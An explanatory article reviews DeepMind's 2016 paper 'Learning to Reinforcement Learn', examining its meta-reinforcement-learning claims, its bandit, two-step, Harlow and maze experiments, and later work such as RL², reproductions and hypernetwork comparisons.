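# "Learning to Reinforcement Learn" (Wang et al., 2016): the paper, its claims and what became of them

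## The paper's background and setup

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* is a machine-learning paper that Jane X. Wang and eight colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, posted online on 17 November 2016. They trained a neural network by trial and error on a long series of related tasks, then stopped changing its weights, the numerical connection strengths that training adjusts. The network still got better at each new task while working on it, and Wang's team concluded that it had acquired its own learning procedure, which ran in its changing internal activity. They revised the paper in January 2017. A shorter version by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, also titled *Learning to reinforcement learn*, presents five experiments instead of seven.

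### Reinforcement learning and recurrent networks

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learning program) acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, but is not told which action was correct. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

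Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy. By 2016 it had produced agents that played Atari video games well, but they needed a great deal of experience to learn. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) put the figure at almost 40 days of non-stop play for one game, compared with two hours for a human player. Their paper, *RL²*, presented nearly the same method as Wang's and came out eight days earlier.

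A network contains weights, which training changes slowly, and activations, which change with every input. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so they can carry information forward. This can be written as $h_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the "hidden state" of activations, and $\theta$ is the set of weights. Even when $\theta$ is fixed, $h_t$ can vary from step to step. Wang's team used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold a value over many steps, with learned gates that control what enters and leaves them.

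Wang et al. trained the weights with advantage actor-critic, a standard method in which the network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic predicts the reward still to come. After the agent acts, the method subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward the agent earned. The difference is called the advantage. A small change to the weights then makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training also moves the critic's prediction toward the reward the agent earned. The method is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model of how the environment responds to actions and so can't use one to plan ahead.

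### Bandits and regret

Much of the paper concerns bandits, named after slot machines. The agent chooses repeatedly among several arms, each with its own unknown payoff rate, and has a limited number of pulls. Pulling the arm with the best record so far exploits what the agent has already found out. Pulling another arm explores, at the risk of a worse payoff, and may turn up something better. The usual measure of failure is cumulative regret:

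$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the mean payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$. Because the formula uses means rather than actual payouts, pulling a worse arm adds to the regret even when that pull wins. With two arms that pay out 75% and 25% of the time, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret.

For any known distribution of bandit problems, some strategy has the lowest average regret, but computing it is often intractable (Kaufmann, 2016, *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*), so there is interest in simpler methods. The Gittins index (1979) scores each arm from that arm's record alone, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest score. Thompson sampling (1933) draws one plausible payoff rate for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Upper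 confidence bound (UCB) methods add to each arm's average a bonus that is larger for arms with few pulls.

Wang's team used all three as benchmarks and described the Gittins index as optimal for a finite horizon (a fixed number of pulls). The standard result, as Duan and colleagues state it, is that the index is Bayes-optimal when the horizon is infinite and later rewards are discounted. Bayes-optimal means that it earns the highest expected reward possible given the task distribution and the observations so far. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) points out that the index is not optimal in this sense for a finite horizon without discounting. He adds that counterexamples with win-or-lose payoffs had been known for some time, although Kaufmann and colleagues had asserted the opposite without proof in 2012.

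The slip probably matters little in practice. In Lattimore's simulations, with payoffs that followed a bell curve, a finite-horizon version of the index was competitive with the fully Bayesian strategy. Still, on a task of fixed length the Gittins index is a very good heuristic rather than the optimal strategy, so a network can slightly outperform it.

### Why a hidden task calls for memory

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) gives a very simple example, in which an agent faces one of two equally likely bandit tasks and its observations don't reveal which. In one task, the left arm always gives a reward of 1 and the right arm always gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The agent gets ten pulls.

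A policy without memory has to pull left with the same probability $p$ every time. It earns $10p$ in the first task and $10(1-p)$ in the second, so it averages 5 whatever $p$ is. An agent with memory can average 9.5. Its first pull is a guess that earns 0.5 on average, but the result reveals which task it is in, so it can earn 1 on each of the other nine pulls. Alver and Precup's trained networks also earned 9.5.

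When payoffs are noisier, the agent has to remember more of its past results. If the good arm pays 90% of the time and the bad arm 10%, a win on the left raises the odds that left is the good arm from even to nine to one. A loss on the left at the next pull brings them back to even. Each result multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so the agent has to keep a running tally and base its choice on that, because nothing it can see at the moment shows which arm is better.

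This situation is called partial observability. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) formalise it by treating the task's identity as a part of the environment's state that is hidden from the agent. The agent observes the rest of the state, its previous action and the previous reward. The best policy then depends on the whole history of observations, or on a summary of it that keeps everything relevant, such as the probability of each possible task given that history.

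In the ten-pull example, the rule "repeat the last arm if it gave a reward, otherwise switch" also earns 9.5. It uses only the previous action and reward, and few people would call it a reinforcement learning algorithm. Good adaptation on an easy family of tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network is doing anything elaborate.

### Learning with fixed weights before 2016

Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell had already argued in *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* (1990) that a network could learn without changing its weights. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Conwell showed in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* that ordinary training could produce such a network. Wang's team presented their work as an extension of this result.

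The 2001 work used supervised learning, in which the network receives correct answers. A companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), describes the setup. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous input, and it had to produce the answer to the new one. After a run of examples from one function, the researchers switched to another. Because each answer arrived a step late, the network could not simply copy it. To do well, it had to infer the current function from the earlier pairs and hold that information in its activations.

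One family of tasks contained the sixteen logical functions of two yes-or-no inputs, such as AND and XOR, with 256 random examples of a function before the next one began. Another contained quadratic functions of two variables,

$$y = ax_1^2 + bx_2^2 + cx_1x_2 + dx_1 + ex_2 + f,$$

with coefficients between −1 and 1. Of the recurrent designs that Younger and colleagues tried, only the LSTM fully succeeded. Training on the quadratics took 25,000 passes through the data. After that the network could learn a fresh quadratic from some 30 to 35 examples, and the network trained on logical functions needed about ten for a new function. In their view any recurrent network is already a learner of sorts, and one with random weights is "simply a very inefficient learning machine" that training can improve.

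They also examined the networks' memory cells. In the logic network, the cells represented the sixteen functions with a four-digit binary code, so this network had learned to recognise which of sixteen familiar functions it was given. For a third family, whose members differ in three continuous parameters, the network stored three continuous values. It was therefore already reasonable, fifteen years before Wang's paper, to ask whether such a network learns a new task or identifies a known one.

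### The setup of deep meta-RL

Learning from rewards differs from learning from correct answers in two ways. A reward shows only how good the chosen action was, not how good the alternatives would have been. The agent's choices also determine what data it gets, so it has to learn how to explore as well as how to use what it finds. Wang's team called their method deep meta-reinforcement learning, or deep meta-RL. They credited the term "meta-RL" to Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues, who first used it in 1996 for a system without a neural network.

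The method starts from a task distribution $D$, a set of related tasks with a probability for each. At the start of an episode (one run on one task), the program draws a task from $D$ and resets the LSTM's hidden state, so only the weights carry anything over from the previous task. At every step, the network receives the current observation $x_t$, its last action $a_{t-1}$ and the last reward $r_{t-1}$. It updates its hidden state and outputs action probabilities and a value prediction, and the program samples an action from those probabilities. Because the sampling happens outside the network, the network needs the last action as an input to link the last reward to the action that produced it.

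Over many episodes actor-critic training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward per episode,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim D}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, m,\theta\right]\right],$$

where $m$ is the task drawn and $T$ the number of steps. The average over tasks does a lot of the work here. When different tasks reward different actions, no fixed habit scores well on all of them, whereas a cheap early pull that reveals the good arm raises the total. Actor-critic is the outer algorithm in this arrangement. The inner procedure is whatever the trained network does, through its activations, to adapt within an episode.

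To test the agent, the experimenters freeze its weights and draw new tasks. The hidden state still resets at the start of each episode. If the agent's choices improve during an episode, the outer algorithm cannot be the cause, because it is no longer running.

In some tests, the tasks were new draws from the training distribution, but in others the team deliberately changed the distribution or used images the network had never seen. Beck and colleagues say the method directly approximates the Bayes-optimal policy for its training distribution, and warn that it may generalise poorly to tasks outside it.

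### The four claims

The paper makes four claims that later evidence can bear on.

1. The activations of the trained network implement a reinforcement learning procedure of their own, which Wang and colleagues call "a second, quite separate RL procedure". On a weak reading this says that behaviour adapts to reward while the weights are frozen, and tests of behaviour can establish that much. A stronger reading is that the activations keep estimates and update them in a way that deserves the name of an algorithm. To support it, someone has to look inside the network, or at least rule out cheap rules like the one that solves the ten-pull bandit.

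2. The inner procedure can differ greatly from the outer algorithm, and Wang and colleagues go as far as "in arbitrary ways". Since the outer algorithm is model-free, one natural test is whether the trained agent behaves as if it planned with a model of its task.

3. The inner procedure exploits the structure that the training tasks share. Take two arms that pay with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. A loss on one arm is then as informative as a win on the other, and a single tally is enough for both. A network that has picked this up should beat methods that treat the arms as unrelated. It should also do worse than a network trained on unrelated arms when the arms really are unrelated, so the claim predicts a cost as well as a gain.

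4. All this emerges from three ingredients, without special engineering: a recurrent network trained by deep reinforcement learning, a training set of interrelated tasks, and the last action and reward as inputs.

The word "emerges" in the fourth claim is imprecise. The training objective directly rewards adaptation, and Duan and colleagues write that essentially the same objective forces the agent to integrate everything it has received and keep adjusting its strategy. Nobody designed the form of the inner procedure, but people still chose the tasks, the memory architecture and when the hidden state resets. Beck and colleagues say the whole field shifts human effort from designing learning algorithms to designing training environments and the parts of the algorithm left open to learning. Removing an ingredient, such as the reward input, can show that the network needs it. It is harder to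 determine whether the three ingredients together are enough, because success on a few families of tasks doesn't show how well the same method would work on others.

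## The seven experiments of 2016

Wang and colleagues ran six of the seven experiments themselves. The seventh comes from *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* by Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), a DeepMind paper that shares two authors with theirs. Wang and colleagues presented the experiments as proofs of concept and did not systematically compare network designs. The first five experiments used an LSTM with 48 units. The last two used larger networks because the agent had to work from images.

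### Two arms with fixed payoffs

In the first experiment, each of two arms gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0. The program drew the two probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Training lasted 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each, or two million pulls. Wang's team then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index. An agent that pulled at random would have a regret of about 17 per episode, since the gap between the arms averages one third and half of its pulls would be on the worse arm.

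Part of the network's lead over the first two methods may come from receiving the trial number as an input. All its episodes had lasted 100 trials, so it could learn to stop exploring near the end, when little time is left to use new information. Standard UCB can't do this. As Lattimore notes, the finite-horizon Gittins index approaches an arm's plain average toward the end of the run, while the UCB score grows. The team later described the result more modestly, calling the network's performance "comparable to standard bandit algorithms" in the slides for a December 2017 talk, *Multiple scales of task and reward-based learning* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2017).

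The network's curve is also an average over the best five of 100 settings, each with a randomly drawn learning rate and discount factor. Wang's team picked the five on half of the 300 test episodes and plotted their regret on the other half, so luck on the plotted episodes can't explain the result. But the curve describes the best runs, not a typical one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that taking a maximum across runs biases reported scores upward, and according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five runs are almost always too few for strong claims. Five examples are enough to show that such a network can learn a good bandit procedure, but the bandit plots don't show how often training produces one.

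As a control, the team removed the last reward from the network's inputs and left the other inputs in place. Performance fell to chance, as it did with correlated arms and in the two-step task described below. No agent could have beaten chance without rewards, because in all these tasks they are the only clue to what distinguishes one episode from another. The result confirms that the network needs reward information and that the answer doesn't leak in some other way. It doesn't show which procedure the network applies to that information, because a running tally, a full Bayesian calculation and a simple habit of repeating the last rewarded action would all fail in the same way.

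The second experiment made the arms dependent. If one arm paid with probability $p$, the other paid with probability $1-p$. Wang's team used four versions:

- uniform, with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1
- easy, with payoff rates of 0.9 and 0.1
- medium, with 0.75 and 0.25
- hard, with 0.6 and 0.4

They trained networks on each version and on the independent arms of the first experiment, then tested every network on all five distributions. Networks trained on correlated arms beat those trained on independent arms on the correlated tasks. Training on any of the correlated versions hurt performance on independent arms. This is the paper's best evidence for its third claim, that the inner procedure exploits the structure of the training tasks, because the results showed both the gain and the predicted loss in performance.

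Networks trained on correlated arms performed only about as well as the Gittins index, which ignores the correlation. The procedure they needed was also simple. With payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25, the best possible agent keeps a single tally and pulls the arm that the tally shows is more likely to be the better one. Calculated from the task's rules, this agent makes about two wrong pulls in 100 trials, for a regret of about 1, compared with 25 for random choice.

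Some of the training carried over between versions. Networks trained on the easy or medium version did well on the uniform one, and on the hard version they matched or slightly beat networks that had trained on it. Networks trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other correlated tasks. However, these tests covered only closely related tasks, which all had two arms with win-or-lose payoffs and differed only in their payoff probabilities.

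### Paying for information

With correlated arms, the agent never had to give up reward to learn something. In the third experiment, it had to choose between reward and information. There were eleven arms with fixed payouts and only five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms, the target, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The target changed at random between episodes. The eleventh arm paid a tenth of the target's number, from 0.1 to 1.0, so a payout of 0.2 meant that the target was arm 2.

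On the first pull, the eleventh arm is the worst choice in immediate terms. It pays 0.55 on average, while a random pick among the other ten pays $(9\times1+5)/10=1.4$. But it reveals the target, which the agent can then pull four times:

$$0.55+4\times5=20.55$$

The alternative is to try new arms until the target turns up and then stay with it. The total is 25 if the target comes first, 21 if it comes second, then 17, 13 and 9. In the remaining half of the cases the agent never finds it and earns 5. The average is

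$$\frac{25+21+17+13+9+5\times5}{10}=11.0.$$

This second figure is calculated from the task's rules and does not appear in the paper. Giving up 0.85 on the first pull gains more than 9 overall.

The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the target arm for the rest of the episode, which is the optimal strategy. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched among the possible targets, because it only pulls arms that might be the best and the eleventh arm never is. UCB did worse still, because it tries every arm once before favouring any, and an episode allows only five pulls for eleven arms.

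The result shows that the network's behaviour can differ sharply from standard bandit methods, but it is less clear what it shows about an inner procedure that explores. The informative arm was always in the same position, and the hidden state holds no information about the task at the start of an episode. The first pull is therefore a fixed choice that the outer algorithm stored in the weights over many episodes. The activations only have to read a number and hold it for four trials. Wang's team also made the number easier to read by giving each possible reward its own input line, "to facilitate learning". This small piece of engineering qualifies the fourth claim, that the result emerges without any.

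### Changing payoffs

The fourth experiment again used two arms that give a reward with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, but now $p$ jumped to new values during the episode. The jumps were frequent in some episodes and rare in others, and the agent could tell which kind it was in only from the rewards. When the probabilities change often, old results soon become misleading, so a good learner should rely more on recent ones.

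One of the benchmarks was the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a model of learning from psychology. It keeps an estimated value $V$ for an option and adjusts it after each reward $r$:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. The best single rate for this mix of episodes was 0.5, at which each new result counts as much as all earlier ones together. The network had lower regret than this rule, UCB or Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling was not a very strong baseline, because the version used assumed that payoffs drift gradually at one fixed speed, whereas in the task as described they jump at two different rates.

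Wang's team then tested whether the network adjusted its own learning rate. They joined test episodes of the same kind into blocks of ten and fitted versions of the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the choices in each block. Versions with a separate learning rate for each block fit the network's choices better than versions with a single rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The fitted rates were higher in blocks where payoffs changed quickly. When the team fitted the same models to an agent that used a fixed rate of 0.5, separate rates brought no benefit, so the fitting method was not producing the effect by itself.

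This supports the second claim to some extent, since the outer algorithm trained with one fixed learning rate and was switched off during the test. But a fitted learning rate describes the network's choices, and the network need not contain any such quantity. A procedure that infers which arm is currently better would hardly react to one loss while it assigns that arm a high probability of being better, but would react strongly after a run of unexpected outcomes. It could easily produce higher fitted rates in volatile blocks without estimating volatility. Wang's team found that adding a parameter for unexplained choices improved the fit, and concluded that the network was not running exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Fitting over ten episodes at a time also can't show how quickly the network adjusted within one episode.

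### The two-step task

The fifth experiment tests most directly whether the inner procedure can differ in kind from the outer algorithm. It uses a version of the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to separate model-free learning from planning with a model. In Wang's version, the agent starts each trial in state $S_1$ and picks one of two actions. Action $a_1$ leads to state $S_2$ 75% of the time and to $S_3$ otherwise, and action $a_2$ has the reverse probabilities. One of the two second-stage states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Which state is better changes at random between episodes, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

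If $S_2$ is the good state, then $a_1$ is worth $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$ and $a_2$ is worth 0.3. The paper instead gives 0.9 and 0.1, which are the values of the second-stage states. It also calls the transition from $a_2$ to $S_3$ rare, but the rare one is from $a_2$ to $S_2$.

The usual test measures how often the agent repeats its first action after each kind of trial. Suppose it picks $a_2$, lands in $S_2$ by a rare transition and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner strengthens the action it took, so it tends to pick $a_2$ again. A planner assigns $S_2$ a higher value and switches to $a_1$, which usually leads there.

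| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

The trained network showed the pattern expected of a planner, which Wang's team described as "perfectly model-based". On the conventional reading of that pattern, the model-free algorithm that trained the network had produced a planner.

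They immediately added a serious caveat from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), in which Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated different learners on the original two-step task and on a simplified one. The original had common transitions on 70% of trials, a further choice at the second stage and slowly drifting rewards. Planning barely helps on that task. In the simulations, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman also found no gain in accuracy from planning in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), and Wang's team followed them in using a version where planning helps more. Planning also helps more on Akam's simplified task, which has common transitions on 80% of trials and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. On that task the planner won 64.9% of trials and the simple learner 59.4%.

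The changes that made planning worthwhile also made it harder to detect. On the simplified task, even the simple learner's choices depended on the combination of reward and transition, although it ignored transitions. Once this learner has a strong preference, it mostly picks the better action, which more often leads to a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one. Trials with those outcomes therefore tend to begin with a strong preference, so the learner is likely to repeat its choice whatever happened. Akam and colleagues showed that the effect disappears when the statistical analysis includes a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices. Wang's team reported only the simple repeat probabilities.

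Two other strategies are more plausible explanations of a pattern as clean as the network's. The first, which Akam and colleagues call reward-as-cue, treats the last outcome as a signal. It picks $a_1$ after a reward in $S_2$ or a failure in $S_3$, and $a_2$ after a reward in $S_3$ or a failure in $S_2$. This rule reproduces the planner's column of the table without looking ahead. In Wang's task, a single outcome identifies the good state 90% of the time, so from the second trial on the rule would earn $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$ per trial, out of a possible 0.70. The second strategy keeps a running estimate of the latent state, here which second-stage state is good, and has a fixed response for each possibility. In Akam's simulations it performed about as well as the planner, and only a detailed comparison of fitted models could distinguish the two.

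Wang's team wrote that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's state can produce the same pattern, and added, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". Later work on such networks addressed the latent-state explanation directly. In 2015, Akam and colleagues had outlined a better behavioural test, which occasionally swaps the common and rare transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind. After a swap, a reward in $S_2$ no longer always favours $a_1$, so a fixed response to the last outcome stops working, but planning still works. Wang's version kept the transitions constant, so it couldn't distinguish planning from a fixed response.

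The experiment supports a weaker form of the second claim. The network did not choose like a simple model-free learner that credits whichever action preceded a reward. This does not show that the inner procedure plans, and it is even weaker evidence that the procedure can differ from the outer algorithm "in arbitrary ways".

### Harlow's monkeys

The sixth experiment copied a famous study by the psychologist Harry Harlow. In 1949 Harlow showed monkeys two objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The same object hid the food for a fixed number of trials, while the objects' left-right positions varied, and then a new pair replaced them. The monkeys had to guess on the first trial with each pair, but from the outcome they could work out which object to choose on the remaining trials.

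According to Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, the monkeys were right on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems and on over 90% in the last 112 of the 344 problems. Wang's team overstated this result when they wrote that after practice the monkeys always chose correctly from the second trial on.

In the DeepMind version, the agent saw an 84-by-84-pixel picture of a simulated screen and turned its view left or right. It first had to hold its gaze on a central cross, which earned a small reward. Two photographs then appeared, and it chose one by centring its view on it. Throughout an episode of up to ten trials, one photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other −1, while the photographs switched sides at random. Training used a pool of 1,000 photographs, and the test used 1,000 new ones.

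The successful networks chose correctly from the second trial on, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. This test requires the most transfer of any in the paper, because the network had to attach a role to an image it had never seen. The same rule solves the ten-pull bandit, but here it applies to images instead of arms. Wang's team saw "an implicit understanding of the task structure" in this behaviour. Researchers had earlier disputed whether Harlow's monkeys deserved such a description, and Medin argued that their improvement need not involve any complex process of abstraction. The team did report that the same system solved a harder version, in which only one image recurred, either as the one to choose or as the one to avoid, and its partner was new on every trial.

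Training was unreliable. The team compared a network with one LSTM to one with two stacked LSTMs, and ran the best settings for each from 100 random starting points (seeds). The stacked network reached ceiling performance in 43% of runs and the single one in 26%. The paper's training curves average only the top 40 of 100 seeds, which for the stacked network leaves out every run that missed the ceiling, and the plot of accuracy by trial number comes from a single agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against dropping runs in this way when the failures are part of how an algorithm behaves. To their credit, Wang's team also plotted all 100 seeds, and without that plot readers would not know the 43% figure. The failed runs matter for the fourth claim because they show that the three ingredients were enough for one-shot learning in some runs but didn't guarantee it.

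The network also needed far more practice than the monkeys. Wang's team compared the seeds at episode 100,000, whereas Harlow's monkeys had 344 problems. But the monkeys could already see and direct their gaze before training began.

### Finding a goal in a maze

The last experiment reinterpreted work by Mirowski and colleagues, who had trained agents to find a goal in 3D mazes from a first-person view and did not describe this as meta-learning. In the maze that Wang's team discussed, the layout stayed the same and the goal was in one of four alcoves, chosen at random for each episode. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the central corridor and had to find the goal again. Wang's team reported that the agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A feedforward network, which has no memory, showed no such improvement.

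The original results are more detailed, and they complicate the story. Mirowski's team measured the average time to the first goal and to later ones over 100 test episodes, using the best agent of each type:

| Agent | First goal | Later goals |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, images only | 9.3 s | 9.0 s |
| Single LSTM, images only | 15.3 s | 3.2 s |
| Stacked LSTM with extra inputs and training tasks | 10.7 s | 2.7 s |

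The third row most closely matches the 100 and 30 steps. The agent in that row is not a pure example of Wang's method, because it received its own velocity as well as the last action and reward, and it trained on two additional tasks, predicting depth and recognising places it had already visited.

The agent in the second row received neither the last action nor the last reward, yet it still returned to the goal about five times faster than it first found it. Presumably it could see where the goal was and remember the location. The third of Wang's three ingredients is thus unnecessary when the observations already contain the information the reward would supply. The reward input is essential in the bandit tasks because the observations there lack that information.

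Wang's team offered the maze as evidence that their approach scales to larger problems, but the results in Mirowski and colleagues' original paper are less encouraging. In a small maze where the goal moved between episodes, the best agent took 14.0 seconds to find the goal the first time and 7.1 seconds to return to it. In a larger maze, none of the agents returned to the goal meaningfully faster than they had first found it, and the best-scoring agent took 15.4 seconds the first time and 15.0 afterwards. Mirowski and colleagues attributed this to the maze's size and difficulty. They also expected their agents to struggle in mazes with a new layout each time, because a stacked LSTM has limited capacity for rapid memory.

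## RL², reproductions and analyses of the networks, 2016 to 2026

### How RL² differs from deep meta-RL

Duan and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, posted RL² on 9 November 2016. The name refers to treating the design of a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reinforcement learning problem. The method works in nearly the same way as deep meta-RL.

The two methods differ mainly in how long the agent keeps its memory. An RL² agent plays several episodes of the same task, and Duan's team call the whole series a trial. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. An extra input signals the end of each episode. Training maximises reward over the whole trial, so a slow search in the first episode can be worthwhile if it raises the reward in the second.

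Duan's team used a network of 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but somewhat simpler. Their outer algorithm was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. This combination worked as well as Wang's LSTM and actor-critic training, so the basic effect doesn't depend on one network design or one outer algorithm.

RL² also used different tasks, most of which had little structure to exploit. The arms of the bandits were independent, and a second set of tasks consisted of randomly generated MDPs. These experiments therefore tested whether a learned procedure could match good general-purpose algorithms. They provide little evidence for or against Wang's third claim, that the inner procedure exploits structure shared by the training tasks.

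The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 random bandit problems for some of the settings Duan's team tried.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
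| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned an average of 78.7 and the Gittins index 78.3. The difference could be chance unless every method faced the same 1,000 problems, because the best arm's payoff rate varies from problem to problem, giving each average a calculated standard error of about 0.5. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² clearly fell behind, achieving 88% of the Gittins index's gain over random choice.

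To find the cause, Duan's team used supervised learning to train the same network on records of the Gittins index's choices. The trained network performed as well as the index, which showed that it could carry out a procedure of that quality but that reinforcement learning had failed to find one. Duan's team concluded that a better outer algorithm would help. The discount factor may also have contributed. They trained with a factor of 0.99, under which a reward 100 pulls away counts for 37% of an immediate one and a reward 500 pulls away for less than 1%. This gives an agent little incentive to explore 50 arms for the sake of the last few hundred pulls.

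On the random MDPs, RL² again did worse relative to the hand-designed methods as the tasks got longer. Each MDP had ten states and five actions, and an episode lasted ten steps. Over ten episodes RL² earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best hand-designed method. Duan's team suggest that RL² did well on the short tasks because they provide too little data to learn how the environment works, and stopping exploration early works better.

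The mazes in their last experiment were harder than the one in Wang's paper in one respect, because the layout changed from task to task as well as the goal. The agent saw only images and had two episodes in each maze. In small mazes it needed 52.4 steps on average to reach the goal in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. But these figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly between runs. Even this agent sometimes forgot where the goal was and searched again. When Duan's team let it continue for five episodes in the small mazes, it got no faster after the second.

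### Reproductions and related experiments

Most public projects follow Wang's paper more loosely than an exact rerun, which would use the same tasks, network and training settings and compare the same measurements. Arthur Juliani described an implementation in *Learning Policies For Learning Policies* (2017), ten weeks after Wang's paper. According to the code's entry on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, it covers the bandits with independent, correlated and changing payoffs. Juliani also added new tasks, including a bandit in which randomly assigned colours show which arm pays.

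In an article on FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning, a programmer described reimplementing the two-step task and the Harlow task from the neuroscience paper that Wang's team published in 2018. The two-step reimplementation is the closest thing to an exact rerun. It used the 2018 paper's settings, trained eight times from different random seeds, and reproduced the paper's plot of the results. *Meta-RL*, a project by the GitHub user BKHMSI, reproduces the findings on the Harlow task in a simulated 3D laboratory and in a simpler one-dimensional version, which also produced one-shot learning.

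These projects make it unlikely that the main effects were artifacts of DeepMind's code. They are much weaker evidence about how reliably training works, which was the main doubt about the Harlow experiment. Eight runs are too few to measure this. If four succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

Other researchers have changed the network or the task. An abstract from April 2026 describes simpler recurrent networks, trained on two arms with correlated payoffs, that also learned to exploit the correlation. It gives no numerical results, and the researchers had yet to analyse how the networks do it. If the result holds up, the LSTM's gates aren't essential for this task.

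*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 network designs on a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted over time. The designs differed in network type, training objective, how strongly training encouraged random actions, and whether noise disturbed the network's internal computations. Thirty trained copies of the best design, an LSTM with noise, had about the same regret over 300 trials as 31 human participants.

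The networks reached that level in a different way from the people. They switched arms on a median of 14.5% of trials, against 31.5% for the humans. Tuzsus's team fitted models of choice to both groups and found that people favoured arms they were uncertain about, as expected of a learner that explores to gain information. The networks didn't, and they tended more strongly to repeat earlier choices. The informative arm never moved in Wang's eleven-armed bandit, but on this task the most informative arm kept changing, and networks with good scores showed no sign of seeking it out.

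### Harder benchmarks

Results on larger problems are mixed. Alver and Precup list several failures of RL², a name they also use for Wang's method. It did poorly when rewards were rare, and a simulated ant trained only to walk forward couldn't walk the other way. On Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, RL² performed badly even in the easiest test. On Alchemy, a benchmark that Jane Wang and others published in 2021, a similar agent did about as well as random choice unless it received information about the task during training.

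Some of this may reflect the particular network rather than the whole approach. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) compared the plain recurrent method with a variant that adds a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The recurrent network reads the agent's history, and the hypernetwork uses the result to set the weights of a separate policy network. The trained parameters are frozen at test time, but the policy's weights still change with experience.

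They also included methods with an explicit training signal for identifying the current task. Every method got the same amount of tuning. The plain recurrent network failed to learn two simulated locomotion tasks, one with a two-legged walker whose physical properties varied and one with a cheetah-like robot that had to run forward or backward. The hypernetwork version learned both. It earned the most reward on three grid mazes and on two tasks of running in a given direction, and it roughly matched the best methods on the walker and on a task with varying target speeds.

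The comparison counts against the idea that Wang's three ingredients are enough in general, although it dates from 2023 and used only three training runs per method on most tasks. The hypernetwork version still learns its inner procedure from reward alone, without a separate objective for identifying tasks, but on some problems the network's architecture determined whether it succeeded.

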